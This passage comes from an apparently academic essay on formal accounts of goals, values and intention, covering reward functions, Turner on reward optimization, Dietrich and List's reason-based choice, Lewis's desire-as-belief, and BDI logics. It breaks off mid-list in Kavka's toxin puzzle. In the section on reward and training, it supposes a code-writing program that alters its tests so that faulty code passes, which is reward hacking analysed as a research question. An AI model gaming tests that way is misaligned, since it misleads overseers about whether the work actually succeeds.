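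Bowling and colleagues defend the axioms against psychological evidence that people choose inconsistently by arguing that the axioms concern goals, not conduct. Someone can have a consistent goal and pursue it badly. This is a fair answer to evidence about mistakes, but it does not cover a person who has thought carefully about happiness and justice and still has no ranking of them, because that person's goal is itself incomplete.

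In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) accept the objection and extend it to living things. They argue that completeness fails because evolution produces organisms in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, and nothing ranks one above the other. This seems to confuse a ranking of organisms with an organism's ranking of its own options. A grasshopper could still rank everything it can do, even if there is no evolutionary ranking of grasshoppers and grass.

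Their argument about independence is better. Suppose an animal seeks as much food as possible while keeping its risk of death at or below 5 percent. A safe field offers 1 unit of food, and a dangerous field offers 10 units with a 10 percent risk, so the animal prefers the safe field. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the animal goes to the field it chose or stays in its burrow, where there is no food and no danger. Choosing the dangerous field now offers 5 units on average with a 5 percent risk, which the animal can accept, while choosing the safe field offers only half a unit. The animal now prefers the dangerous field, which violates independence, so no scalar reward represents its goal. But the example depends on applying the limit to the average risk. An animal that refuses a 10 percent risk whenever it faces one would not enter the dangerous field after the coin toss.

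Two of the critics, Abel and Ho, have since compared rewards to words in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026). On their account, a reward of 7 means nothing alone, and a reward function expresses a preference between policies. Different reward functions can therefore mean the same thing, as different sentences can. They give the example of a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, also aims to beat her previous day's time. If she counts only improvements, she can score the most by repeatedly slowing down and speeding up. But if she gains a point for each minute she improves and loses one for each minute she slips back, the points cancel over any such cycle, so she has no reason to run slowly and her original goal is unchanged. This explains why the same goal can have several reward functions, but it still takes the runner's preference for a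 fast marathon as given.

### Rewards without a task

Researchers call a reward intrinsic when it depends on the agent's own learning or abilities instead of a task. A common curiosity reward is the size of the agent's error when it predicts what it will observe next. The agent gets more reward where its model of the world is poor, so it explores. However, nobody can predict random static on a television screen, so an agent with this reward may watch the static forever. The agent is doing well by this formula, but engineers count the behavior as a failure and change the formula, for example by rewarding improvements in prediction instead of errors.

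Empowerment is a reward for having many options. In a world without chance, it is the logarithm of the number of different states that the agent can reach within a fixed number of steps. Suppose a robot can stay where it is or move one square in any of four directions. From the middle of a room it can reach five squares in one step, which gives log₂ 5, or about 2.3. From a corner it can reach three, which gives about 1.6. The robot will therefore move out of corners, although no one specified anything about corners. But someone chose the formula, the number of steps and which differences between states to count.

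The computer scientist Satinder Singh and his colleagues studied rewards that nobody writes directly. A search procedure tries many reward functions, lets agents learn from each, and keeps the one whose agents do best on a separate measure of fitness. The chosen reward can differ from the fitness measure. For example, if fitness is the number of meals eaten, but agents have to drink before they can eat, a reward for drinking may help them learn to get more meals. In a simulation, the experimenters still write the fitness measure and choose which reward functions the search can try.

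In nature, no experimenter supplies an animal's rewards. Hamidi and Deacon point out that theories which derive these rewards from the animal's bodily needs still rely on evolution to explain why it has those needs. Unlike a designer, evolution has no goals for the animal, so the animal's thirst can be its own even though it did not choose to have it.

A recent household agent shows how much a system can decide for itself while its basic values come from its designers. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, the agent lives in a simulated home and receives no instructions. Its values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which describes ten basic kinds of human motivation. The researchers adapted these to seven. For example, they left out power and tradition as irrelevant to an agent living alone, and they combined kindness and conformity into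 "stewardship", or looking after the home. Each agent has a fixed list of weights, w, for the seven values. Its aim is to maximize the sum of

w · ΔV

over all its actions, where ΔV lists how much an action adds to each value. If cleaning adds 5 to stewardship and a snack adds 4 to enjoyment, an agent with equal weights will clean. Doubling the weight on enjoyment makes it eat instead.

The agent's language model proposes what to do next and criticizes its own proposals, and a conventional planning program turns them into actions. Zhang and colleagues describe the agent as "self-driven" because it generates its own smaller goals, such as tidying the kitchen, without being told to. But they chose the seven values and they fix the weights, which they call an "assigned persona", so a month of cleaning cannot reduce the weight the agent gives to stewardship.

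### The reward in training and the goal that results

The AI researcher Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a trained system may end up pursuing something other than the reward its designer wrote. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. An agent trained to eat pizza would qualify if it preferred the reward without pizza to pizza without the reward.

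Turner's argument depends on how training works. In policy-gradient methods, a program tries various actions and receives rewards, and the training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. The reward determines the size and direction of each adjustment, but the program need not represent or predict the reward. If engineers switch off the reward after training, the program will keep acting as before. In one well-known game, agents rewarded for reaching a coin learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin had always been.

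In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his claim to policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the environment. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that many other reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward. Some programs, for instance, choose the action they predict will bring the most reward. Whether a system trained with rewards aims at reward therefore depends on the algorithm and on what the system has learned.

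Behaviour can also be hard to interpret. Suppose a program that writes software earns reward when its code passes a set of tests, and it learns to alter the tests so that faulty code passes. It has chosen reward over the task, which is some evidence that it is a reward optimizer. But it may instead have learned to make tests pass, whether or not it gets a reward. To find out, we would have to see what it does when passing the tests is no longer what earns the reward.

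The essay *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states an agent tries to bring about from the measure of success that shapes which states it pursues. If a system's training ends before it is used, only the first still affects what it does. People keep learning all their lives, so both affect what they do. A man may come to love a café because he liked its coffee, then keep going for the company long after the coffee gets worse. Nobody assigned him that goal, just as nobody assigned the game agent the goal of reaching the end of the level. Its designers wanted it to get the coin.

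## Values as reasons for preferring

A man who goes to cafés for the company and a man who goes for the coffee may rank all the cafés in town in the same order. The same utility function then describes both. But if the regulars start meeting somewhere else, the man who wants company will follow them and the man who wants coffee will stay. A preference ranking leaves out the reasons for each man's preferences, and those reasons are much of what people mean by someone's values.

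A decision theorist can reply that the ranking was too coarse. If we ask the two men about more detailed options, such as bad coffee with old friends or good coffee among strangers, their rankings will differ. This reply works as long as each man keeps caring about the same things, but people also change their minds about what matters. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2010) points out that rational choice theory offers little explanation of such changes, because theorists usually assume that preferences are fixed and come from outside the theory.

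### From reasons to a ranking

Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, derive an agent's preferences from her reasons and from how she weighs them. Options have properties. A job may pay well, for example, or be close to home. A property is a motivating reason if it can affect how the agent ranks the options that have it. Let M be the set of her motivating reasons at some time, and let M(x) be the ones that option x has. The theory has two axioms:

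Axiom 1: if M(x) and M(y) are the same, the agent is indifferent between x and y.

Under Axiom 2, if more reasons start to motivate the agent, but neither x nor y has any of them, her preference between x and y stays the same.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences obey both axioms, whatever motivates her, if and only if there is a single weighing relation ≥ between sets of reasons such that

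x ≿ y exactly when M(x) ≥ M(y)

for every M that could motivate her.

To prove this, suppose that in one state of mind the agent compares x, which has the reasons S, with y, which has the reasons T. In another state of mind she compares two other options, x′ and y′, which also have the reasons S and T. Now consider a third state, which Dietrich and List assume is always possible, in which she is motivated only by the reasons that motivate her in both of the first two. Moving to this state from either of the others removes only reasons that neither option she compared there had, so by Axiom 2 both preferences stay the same. By Axiom 1, she is now indifferent between x and x′, and between y and y′. She must therefore rank x against y exactly as she ranks x′ against y′, so her preference depends only on S and T.

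Suppose a woman is choosing between a job in a solicitor's office and a job in a library. The office pays well. The library is near her home and closes at five. At first she thinks only about pay and distance, and pay matters more to her, so she prefers the office. Then she notices how much the evenings matter to her. The office still has one reason in its favour, good pay, but the library now has two, and she prefers the library. Her weighing relation was the same throughout:

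{near home, free evenings} > {good pay} > {near home}

We can also give each reason a weight, such as 3 for good pay, 2 for being near home and 4 for free evenings. The office wins by 3 to 2 at first, and the library wins by 6 to 3 afterwards.

The woman knew all along when the library closed, so no new fact changed her mind. It is plausible that she always preferred free evenings and had merely overlooked them. A similar explanation is less plausible for another of Dietrich and List's examples, a businessman who survives a plane crash and decides to devote his life to charity instead of income. He presumably knew about charities before the crash and did not much care about them. Dietrich and List leave open how a reason comes to motivate someone. For example, a politician may know that a policy will lead to war but be unmoved until a survivor's account makes her understand what war is like.

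Axiom 2 is perhaps too easy to protect from counterexamples. Dietrich and List imagine a man who prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant that serves no alcohol. He starts to care about having Bordeaux wine with dinner, becomes more sophisticated about food, and now prefers the vegan restaurant. Neither place serves wine, so he seems to violate the axiom. They answer that another reason, sophisticated food, must have started to motivate him too. They may well be right, but if a theorist can always add a hidden reason, no behaviour could refute the axiom. We would need separate evidence of the reason, such as what the man orders elsewhere.

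The weighing relation can also be cyclic when the preferences it generates are not. In another of their examples, the only cars for sale are a Hummer, which is fast and big, a Beetle, which is fast and green, and a hybrid, which is big and green. A buyer who thinks about only two properties at a time might rank speed above size, size above greenness, and greenness above speed. These rankings form a cycle, yet in each state of mind she ranks the three cars in a consistent order. Dietrich and List prove that such cycles are impossible if, for every possible combination of reasons, some option has exactly that combination. If the cars for sale included one that was only fast, one that was only big and one that was only green, the buyer would have to rank the three properties when all of them mattered to her.

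A single reason also does not always have a weight. A long contract counts in favour of a job the woman would enjoy and against a job she would hate, so no fixed number represents its importance. The general theorem covers this case because it compares whole sets of reasons.

Dietrich and List also interpret the formula as an account of what someone ought to prefer. M then contains the reasons that really count, whether or not they motivate the person. A policy maker might favour invading an oil-producing country because an invasion would make oil cheap, which explains the preference without justifying it. Someone else might have the right reasons but weigh them badly. Dietrich and List accept that the formula does not settle which reasons count, or how much each one counts.

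### Wanting to want something

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other creatures in caring about which of their desires move them to act. He called a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. In his best-known example, two addicts crave the same drug and also want to stop taking it. One wants to be moved by his desire to stop. The other, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, does not care which desire moves him.

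The philosopher Richard Jeffrey found a way to represent this in decision theory in "Preference among Preferences" (1974). In Jeffrey's version of the theory, agents rank propositions, which are things that can be true or false. "I prefer smoking" is itself a proposition, so an agent can rank it too. Let S be smoking and N be not smoking. A reluctant smoker has both of these preferences:

S ≻ N

(N ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ N)

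A smoker may prefer smoking to not smoking, but also prefer to have the opposite preference. These preferences don't contradict each other, because the first is between two acts and the second is between two states of his own mind. A contented smoker ranks the acts the same way, so a ranking of acts alone can't distinguish the two smokers.

But the second line can be true of a smoker who doesn't endorse not smoking. Suppose an employer pays a bonus to anyone who loses the desire to smoke. A man who sees nothing wrong with cigarettes might prefer to prefer not smoking, just for the money. The formula is the same, and only his reason for the higher preference is different.

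In 1975 Gary Watson, another philosopher, raised a deeper problem by asking why second-order desires, which are themselves desires, should represent what a person really values. If the smoker needs a third-order desire to make the second-order one his own, he will need a fourth-order desire to make the third his own, and so on. And if a hypnotist could make the woman in the earlier example rank promises above sleep, he could also make her prefer to have that ranking.

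Higher-order desires can also be worse than the desires they concern. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery although he has learned to think of this as theft. He tries to pray to become a better boy, one who would turn Jim in. On the view that a second-order desire makes a value one's own, Huck's own value is respect for slave owners and his loyalty to Jim is an alien impulse, but most readers think the opposite.

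Frankfurt answered that a person can stop the regress by committing himself wholeheartedly to a desire. He later explained this as being satisfied with the desire and having no wish to change it. This ends the regress, but a skilled hypnotist could also produce that satisfaction. Frankfurt accepted that the history of a desire makes no difference to whether it is the person's own, which many of his critics find hard to believe. The second-order ranking therefore adds conflict with oneself to the description of a person, but it does not settle what makes a desire the person's own.

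### Desire as belief about the good

Watson thought that to value something is to judge it good, which is different from having a desire about one's desires. If he is right, perhaps a rational person's desires match her beliefs about what is good. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that no belief requires any particular desire. David Lewis defended a version of Hume's view in *Desire as belief* (1988). On this version, we tend to do what we believe will serve our desires, and without desires nothing would move us.

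Lewis used probability theory to argue against one way of tying desires to beliefs. Let A be that the town builds a bridge, and let G be that building it would be good. On the view Lewis attacked, a rational agent desires A exactly as strongly as she believes G. Write D(A) for the strength of her desire, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P(G) for the probability she gives to G:

D(A) = P(G)

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, restate a later and simpler form of the argument. Lewis assumed that merely learning that A is true should not change how much the agent desires it. If D′(A) is her desire after she learns A, then

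D′(A) = D(A)

If her desires match her beliefs at all times, they must also match after she learns A, when the probability of G is P(G given A). So

D′(A) = P(G given A)

Putting the three equations together,

P(G given A) = P(G)

This could be true by luck at one moment, but Lewis showed that learning something new can then make it false. Suppose the agent starts with four equally likely cases: the town builds a good bridge, builds a bad one, turns down a good one or turns down a bad one. G is true in two of the four, so P(G) = 1/2. It is true in one of the two cases where the town builds, so P(G given A) = 1/2 as well.

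Suppose she learns only that A or G is true. An official might tell her that if the council turns the bridge down, it will be turning down a good one. This rules out the case in which both A and G are false and leaves the other three equally likely. G is true in two of them, so P(G) rises to 2/3. But P(G given A) is still 1/2, because the evidence rules out none of the cases in which the town builds. If her desire for the bridge matches her belief that it is good, that desire should be 2/3 now and 1/2 once she learns that the town will build it. But Lewis assumed that learning this would not change her desire. He concluded that desires do not match beliefs in this way, since the alternative was to give up the standard rule for learning from evidence.

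Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, reply that Lewis keeps the meaning of "good" fixed while the agent's beliefs change. Suppose "the bridge would be good" means "I approve of the bridge". Then its meaning depends on the speaker's state of mind, and after the official's news the sentence may express a different proposition, whose probability matches her desire.

Lewis considered this and thought it made a match too easy to find. If an agent's desire for the bridge is 1/2 and she also expects a fair coin toss, her desire equals the probability she gives to "the coin will land heads", but that proposition doesn't mean that the bridge would be good. Hájek and Pettit answer that some ethical theories give a good reason for the proposition to vary. On one such theory, the right act is the one that would do the most good on average, according to the agent's own beliefs about what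 will happen, so the condition for an act to be right for her changes when her beliefs change.

Their answer is more convincing for "right" than for "good". If "good" means "I approve", then two neighbours who argue about whether the bridge would be good are only reporting their attitudes, and both may be correct. Hájek and Pettit suggest that people who assume their minds work alike can treat a difference in attitude as a sign that somebody has gone wrong. That gives the neighbours a reason to keep talking, but they still have nothing to disagree about.

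Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, rejects the argument. In his view, anyone who accepts the match between desire and belief must take the strength of the belief that A would be good to be the conditional probability that things go well given A. Learning A cannot change a probability that already assumes A, so Lewis's last equation always holds. It is difficult, however, to find a proposition with the required probability. After the official's news, that probability would have to be 1/2, but only three equally likely cases remain, and any proposition about them has a probability of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Adding a coin toss provides a proposition with probability 1/2, but Lewis had argued in 1976 that, apart from trivial cases, no fixed proposition can match a conditional probability through every change of belief. Campbell replies that this would be a new argument against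 the view, and that philosophers still dispute the 1976 result.

Bradley and List separate facts from values by describing each possible world as a pair, with one part for all the facts and another for what is good. The probability of the pair is the probability of the facts times the probability of the values. In the bridge example, each of the four cases starts at 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If the agent learns a pure fact, such as that the town will build the bridge, the probability that the bridge would be good does not change. The earlier problem arose because the agent learned "A or G", which mixes fact and value.

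If the probabilities are multiplied in this way, no fact can be evidence about what is good. Yet most people would become more confident that the bridge is good if they learned that an engineer with excellent judgement had praised it. Bradley and List have another reply for cases like this. If whether the town builds the bridge is evidence about whether it would be good, then learning that the town will build it should be allowed to change how much the agent desires it, which makes Lewis's assumption that it changes nothing implausible.

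Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, go further and argue that this assumption conflicts with the decision theory Lewis was using. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of a proposition measures how welcome the news of it would be, and news of something already certain has a value of 0. Suppose you are 99 percent sure of surviving the day, and the news that you won't survive has a value of −99. The two possible pieces of news must average 0, so the news that you will survive has a value of only 1:

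0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−99) = 0

As you become surer of surviving, the value of the news that you will survive falls towards 0. Learning that something is true therefore changes its desirability.

But Bradley and Stefánsson also show that the original view fails for a simpler reason. In their example, two friends, Ann and Bob, fall off a boat and may drown. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, so your desire to save her should be close to 1. Saving both seems about twice as desirable, so your desire to save both should be close to 2, but no belief can have a probability above 1. The view treats things as either good or not good, when they can be good to different degrees.

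In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) proposes that a rational person desires things according to their expected goodness. Suppose you think there is a 95 percent chance that saving Ann has a goodness of 10, and a 5 percent chance that it has none. Your desire to save her should be 9.5, and if saving both is twice as good at each level, your desire to save both should be 19. Bradley and Stefánsson find Broome's proposal consistent with decision theory if the content of propositions about value can vary with the agent's beliefs. So mathematics does not rule out values that are beliefs about the good. Lewis refuted only a version of this view with a fixed proposition, two levels of goodness and an assumption about learning that his opponents can reject.

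### Goodness as fulfilling a concept

None of these arguments depends on what makes a bridge good. In *The Structure of Value* (1967), the philosopher Robert Hartman tried to define goodness itself, in a theory he called formal axiology. He defined a thing as good if it has all the properties in its concept. A good chair has a seat, a back, enough strength to hold a person, and so on.

Hartman distinguished three kinds of value by how many properties a thing's concept contains. Systemic value belongs to things that fit an exact definition, such as a circle, and involves finitely many properties. Extrinsic value belongs to ordinary things such as chairs, which we could describe forever, so he gave it the infinity of the counting numbers. Intrinsic value belongs to unique individuals, above all people, and he gave it a larger infinity. It follows that even as many chairs as there are counting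 numbers would be worth less than one person.

The arithmetic of infinite sizes is not suited to measuring value. A chair that loses one of infinitely many good properties still has the same infinite number of them, so a good chair and a slightly worse one would get the same number. Adding two infinities of the same size also gives an infinity of that size, so two people would have no more value than one, and saving both Ann and Bob would be no better than saving only Ann. Hartman could instead compare the sets of properties directly, since a chair without a back has everything the complete chair has except the back. But then he could not rank a chair without a back against a chair with a weak leg.

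Good examples of bad kinds are an even bigger problem. A thumbscrew is a device for crushing people's thumbs, and a good one causes terrible pain every time. It is rightly a good thing of its kind by Hartman's definition, but that is no reason to want more thumbscrews. Hartman could reply that a thumbscrew harms people, whose value is higher. But that ranking comes from his decision to place people at the top, and his definition of goodness does not explain why they belong there. A murderer can also be a good assassin and a bad human being, and we need to know which concept to judge him by.

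### Richer models of value

Some AI researchers want to keep more of people's reasons in the formal description. In "Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue against designing AI systems simply to satisfy human preferences. They say that people construct many preferences from their values when they have to choose, and that a ranking loses the meaning of those values. They would instead have AI systems follow standards that suit their social roles, such as general assistant, and that the people affected could agree on.

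Joe Edelman and colleagues make a similar criticism in "Full-Stack Alignment" (2025), which proposes aligning AI systems and institutions together. They call for "thick" models of value. Philosophers use "thick" for words such as "cruel" and "generous", which describe and evaluate at once. These models give a value enough structure for a system to tell it from a passing wish and apply it in a new situation. Edelman and colleagues object that utility functions lack this structure and that readers can interpret plain written principles in too many ways.

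An earlier project by Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Edelman shows what such a model might look like. In 2023 they asked 500 Americans how a chatbot should respond to divisive questions, including a request for advice about abortion. A language model interviewed the participants about what they would pay attention to in such a situation and wrote up each answer as a value. Participants then judged whether one person's value was wiser than another's in that context. The result was a graph in which an arrow from one value to another means that people considered the second wiser.

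The graph contains information that a ranking of the chatbot's answers would leave out. Two people might prefer the same answer, one because it respects the user's freedom and the other because it encourages her to talk to her family, and the graph records these reasons separately. What each person attends to resembles a motivating reason in Dietrich and List's theory. A defender of utility functions could still include all this in very detailed descriptions of outcomes, so the graph's advantage is mainly practical. Questioning a stated reason, or applying it to a new case, is easier than inferring it from thousands of choices. But the participants judge what is wiser, and an arrow in the graph does not show that they are right.

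### From "is" to "ought"

Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morality describe how things are and then suddenly switch to how they ought to be, without explaining where the "ought" came from. Similarly, we cannot deduce from even a perfectly accurate formal description of someone's values that anyone should have those values.

Logicians have found it hard to state Hume's point exactly. In 1960 Arthur Prior observed that a statement still follows from itself when we join any other statement to it with "or". "The town will build the bridge" therefore implies "The town will build the bridge or the bridge would be good". If that mixed statement is about value, a statement about value follows from a factual one. If it is merely factual, we can add the factual premise that the town will not build the bridge, and deduce that the bridge would be good. Either way, a statement about value seems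 to follow from factual statements alone.

Bradley and List's pairs allow a version of Hume's point that avoids this problem. Every state of the facts can occur with every state of values, so a purely factual statement never implies a purely evaluative one, and mixed statements count as neither. However, they assume this independence rather than prove it, and many philosophers think that two worlds with the same facts could not differ in value. Bradley and List answer that an agent who does not know the correct ethical theory still has to treat several combinations of facts and values as possible.

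The philosopher G. E. Moore gave a related argument in *Principia Ethica* (1903). Suppose someone defines "good" as "what people desire to desire". We can still ask whether something that people desire to desire is good, and the question seems open in a way that "Is a bachelor unmarried?" does not. Moore concluded that goodness is a different property from the one in the definition, and he thought the same of any other definition of this kind. Hartman knew this argument well and tried to avoid it by defining goodness as a relation between a thing and its concept. But as the thumbscrew shows, we can still sensibly ask whether a thing that fulfils its concept is good.

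Moore's argument proves less than he thought. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it was. A formal definition of goodness might likewise be correct even if people can still sensibly question it. The analogy is limited, though, because chemists could agree on which samples were water before they knew what it was made of, while people who disagree about ethics often disagree about which things are good.

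Despite these objections, we can still describe what a person actually values. A psychologist could discover that free evenings made the woman prefer the library, write down her weighing relation and correctly predict which job she will take next. But if her brother tells her she ought to care more about money, the formula will not help them settle the argument.

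## Intention as commitment to a plan

People cannot always decide what to do by weighing reasons. Suppose a woman is driving to San Francisco tomorrow and can take Highway 101 or Highway 280. The routes are equally quick and pleasant, and she has no preference between them. This evening she picks 280 because she has to take one of them. Her desires and her beliefs about the roads have not changed, but she now intends to take 280. Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, used cases like this to argue that an intention is not just a combination of desires and beliefs.

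### What a decision adds

Once the woman has picked 280, she has new questions to answer, such as where to join the highway and where to stop for coffee. She also has fewer options. If a friend who lives near 101 asks for a lift, she has to refuse or change her plan. Unless something unexpected happens, such as an accident on 280, she won't reconsider her route at the junction. In Bratman's terms, intentions control conduct, have inertia and serve as inputs into further reasoning.

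Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, report two reasons Bratman gives for why people need plans. People have little time to think when the moment to act comes, and they have to coordinate what they do at different times and with other people. Plans usually start out incomplete. For example, someone may decide in autumn to visit Paris in spring, and only later choose a weekend, a train and a hotel.

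Because plans are for coordination, intentions have to fit together in a way that desires don't. In an example from Bratman, a man wants to play basketball today and to finish a paper, knowing that he can't do both. Wanting both isn't irrational, but intending both would be, since no plan that fits his beliefs could include both.

A utility function misses what changed when the woman made up her mind. Both before and after her decision,

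u(280) = u(101)

This correctly implies that either route is fine, but it gives her no reason to look up cafés on 280 instead of cafés on 101. It would be wrong to fix this by adding a small bonus for the route she has picked, because picking a route doesn't make it better. If it did, she could give herself a reason to do something foolish just by deciding to do it.

A better reply is that her policy can include a memory. "Take the route I picked last night" is a valid rule, and following it may have higher expected utility than deciding at the junction, because she can arrange other things around that route. Utility theory can therefore explain why making plans is useful. But the plan is in her memory, not in the utility function, which is the same whichever route she picked.

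Sinhababu's *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* defends the view that intentions are pairs of desires and beliefs. A defender of this view could say that the woman looks for a café on 280 because she wants coffee and now believes she will take 280. But people can expect to do things they don't intend to do. A man who always gives in to office cake may expect to eat some this afternoon and still plan to stay out of the kitchen. To tell him apart from the woman, the defender has to find a difference in their desires, but she had no stronger desire for 280 than for 101.

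In *Minimalism about Intention*, Tenenbaum raises a different objection to Bratman. He thinks theories of practical rationality should return the main role to actions and give intentions a "far more modest role".

Bratman himself thinks a theory of plans does not fully explain what people do intentionally. Suppose a man plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. He knows the games are linked so that he can't hit both targets, but each is hard to hit, so trying for both improves his chances of hitting one. He hits the first target through skill, and therefore intentionally. If hitting it intentionally required intending to hit it, he must have intended to hit the second target too, since he tried just as hard to hit that one. He would then have had two intentions he knew were incompatible, which is irrational. But his strategy is sensible, so Bratman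 concludes that someone can do a thing intentionally without intending to do that very thing.

### Persistent goals

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, tried to express an agent's commitment in logic. They defined intention in terms of belief, preference, action and time, whereas Bratman had treated it as a separate attitude. Meyer and colleagues give a slightly simplified version with three steps. Let φ be a statement, such as "I am in Paris".

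An agent has φ as an achievement goal if she prefers that φ be true at some time and believes that it is false now:

Goal(φ) = Prefer(eventually φ) and Believe(not φ)

The goal is persistent if she keeps it until she believes that φ is true or that it never will be:

PersistentGoal(φ) = Goal(φ), and Goal(φ) until [Believe(φ) or Believe(never φ)]

She intends φ if it is a persistent goal and she believes that she will bring it about by an action of her own:

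Intend(φ) = PersistentGoal(φ) and Believe(eventually I do something that makes φ true)

The last condition separates intentions from hopes. A farmer may keep wanting rain for weeks, until it comes, but he doesn't think he can cause it, so he doesn't intend it.

In the full definition, an agent can also drop a persistent goal for some further reason, which Cohen and Levesque leave unspecified. Meyer and colleagues give the example of a student who is locked out of his dormitory at night and plans to climb the wall. When another student opens the door, the first gives up his goal of climbing the wall, although he has not achieved it and still could. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) criticises Cohen and Levesque for never analysing these further reasons.

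The omission matters because the definition makes a present intention depend on what happens later. Suppose the student gives up on a whim after five minutes. By the simplified definition, he never had a persistent goal, so he never intended to climb the wall. But surely he did intend to, and then changed his mind. If we count whims among the further reasons, he counts as having intended the climb, but almost any passing wish then counts as a commitment too.

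The definition also has trouble with goals whose success the agent can never check. Suppose a general sends a message to an ally and knows he will never learn whether it arrived. The message's arrival can be his goal, but he will never be able to drop that goal as achieved. Meyer and colleagues report that the logicians Andreas Herzig and Dominique Longin therefore changed the goal from φ's being true to the agent's believing φ. This fixes the rule for dropping goals but misdescribes many goals. For example, a father who leaves money for his daughter wants her to live well after his death, when he can no longer have beliefs about her life.

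### Three relations between possible worlds

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, followed Bratman more closely by making intention a separate attitude. "BDI" stands for belief, desire and intention. In their logic, a possible world is a tree with a single past and many future branches, some of which represent actions the agent could take. If the agent doesn't know what the world is like, more than one tree is possible for her.

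Three relations connect the agent's present situation to three sets of trees, which we can call her belief worlds, goal worlds and intention worlds:

Believe(φ): φ is true in every belief world

Goal(φ): φ is true in every goal world

Intend(φ): φ is true in every intention world

Each belief world must have a corresponding goal world, which is the same tree, possibly with some branches removed. Each goal world must have an intention world related to it in the same way. The driver's belief world might have branches for taking 101, taking 280 and staying at home. Her goal world would leave out staying at home, and her intention world would have only 280. The logic can therefore represent her decision even though she liked both routes equally.

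Rao and Georgeff describe several kinds of commitment. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until she believes she has achieved it. A single-minded agent also gives it up if she stops believing it is possible, and an open-minded agent gives it up if it is no longer one of her goals. Rao and Georgeff also include an axiom that no intention lasts forever.

From that axiom they prove that a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe that she has succeeded. She can't keep the intention forever, and she can lose it only by believing that she has achieved it. So if a blindly committed inventor intends to build a perpetual motion machine, he will one day believe that he has built one. Rao and Georgeff admit that their proof never uses the axiom that agents act on their intentions, so the result holds even if the inventor never tries to build the machine.

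### The dentist

A man intends to have a tooth filled and is sure it will hurt, but he does not intend the pain. Bratman's marks of intention help explain why. *Contrastive Intentions* applies them to a man called Ben, who foresees a family's death but does not intend it. Ben doesn't have to work out how to kill the family or find a means that would guarantee their death. Similarly, the dental patient doesn't look for ways to make sure the drill hurts. Under causal theories of intention, the test is instead whether he would still go if the visit no longer led to pain.

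Many simple logics imply that a man who intends to get a filling, and believes that fillings always hurt, also intends the pain. Suppose that intending something means that it is true in every world in a certain set, and that he believes all these worlds are possible. He gets a filling in each of them, and because he believes that fillings always hurt, each is also a world in which he has pain. He therefore intends the pain. The same argument applies to any consequence he foresees with certainty.

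In Cohen and Levesque's theory, this argument holds for preference, because an agent's preferred worlds must be among her belief worlds. The patient therefore prefers that he eventually be in pain. Cohen and Levesque avoid concluding that he intends the pain, because they require an intended goal to persist until the agent believes it has been achieved or never will be. Suppose that on the way he hears about an anaesthetic that may prevent the pain. He then drops pain as a goal, although he believes neither that he has felt it nor that he never will. Pain was therefore not a persistent goal, so he did not intend it.

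But suppose the patient never hears about the anaesthetic, never doubts that the filling will hurt, and expects this sort of pain from nothing else. The goal of pain then lasts exactly as long as the goal of having the filling. He also believes he will cause the pain by going to the dentist, so he intends it under the definition. Whether a patient intends to suffer should not depend on whether he hears about an anaesthetic.

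Rao and Georgeff insist that the patient need not intend the pain, even if he never stops believing that the filling will hurt. In their logic, every belief world needs a matching goal world, but a goal world need not match any belief world. We can therefore add a goal world in which the filling is painless, and a matching intention world. The patient then has the filling in every intention world but pain in only some of them, so he intends only the filling.

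This works, but the same method also removes intentions that the patient ought to have. Someone who intends an end is supposed to intend the means he believes necessary, and the patient believes he can't have the filling without opening his mouth. Yet if we add a world in which the dentist somehow fills the tooth while the patient's mouth is shut, the patient intends to have the filling without intending to open his mouth. Rao and Georgeff's logic gives no rule for adding worlds with painless fillings while leaving out worlds with closed mouths, so whoever builds the model has to know already which consequences are side effects and which are means.

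Their agents also intend every logical truth and everything that follows logically from what they intend. For example, the patient intends that it will either rain or not rain on Tuesday. Meyer and colleagues describe a different logic, by Su and colleagues, that avoids intended side effects, but it allows someone to prefer to have tea and cake without preferring to have tea. Logicians are still looking for a better solution. One recent attempt is *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025), whose title refers to distinctions finer than sets of possible worlds can make.

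### The toxin puzzle

People usually intend to do something because they see some value in doing it. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, imagined a case where only the intention is valuable. An eccentric billionaire shows a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A perfect brain scanner will check whether she has that intention. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to be paid, and the money will be in her account hours before the time to drink it.

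Let the million be worth 100 to her, and the illness −1. The possible results include these:

Intend to drink, and drink: 99

Intend to drink, but don't: 100

Neither intend nor drink: 0

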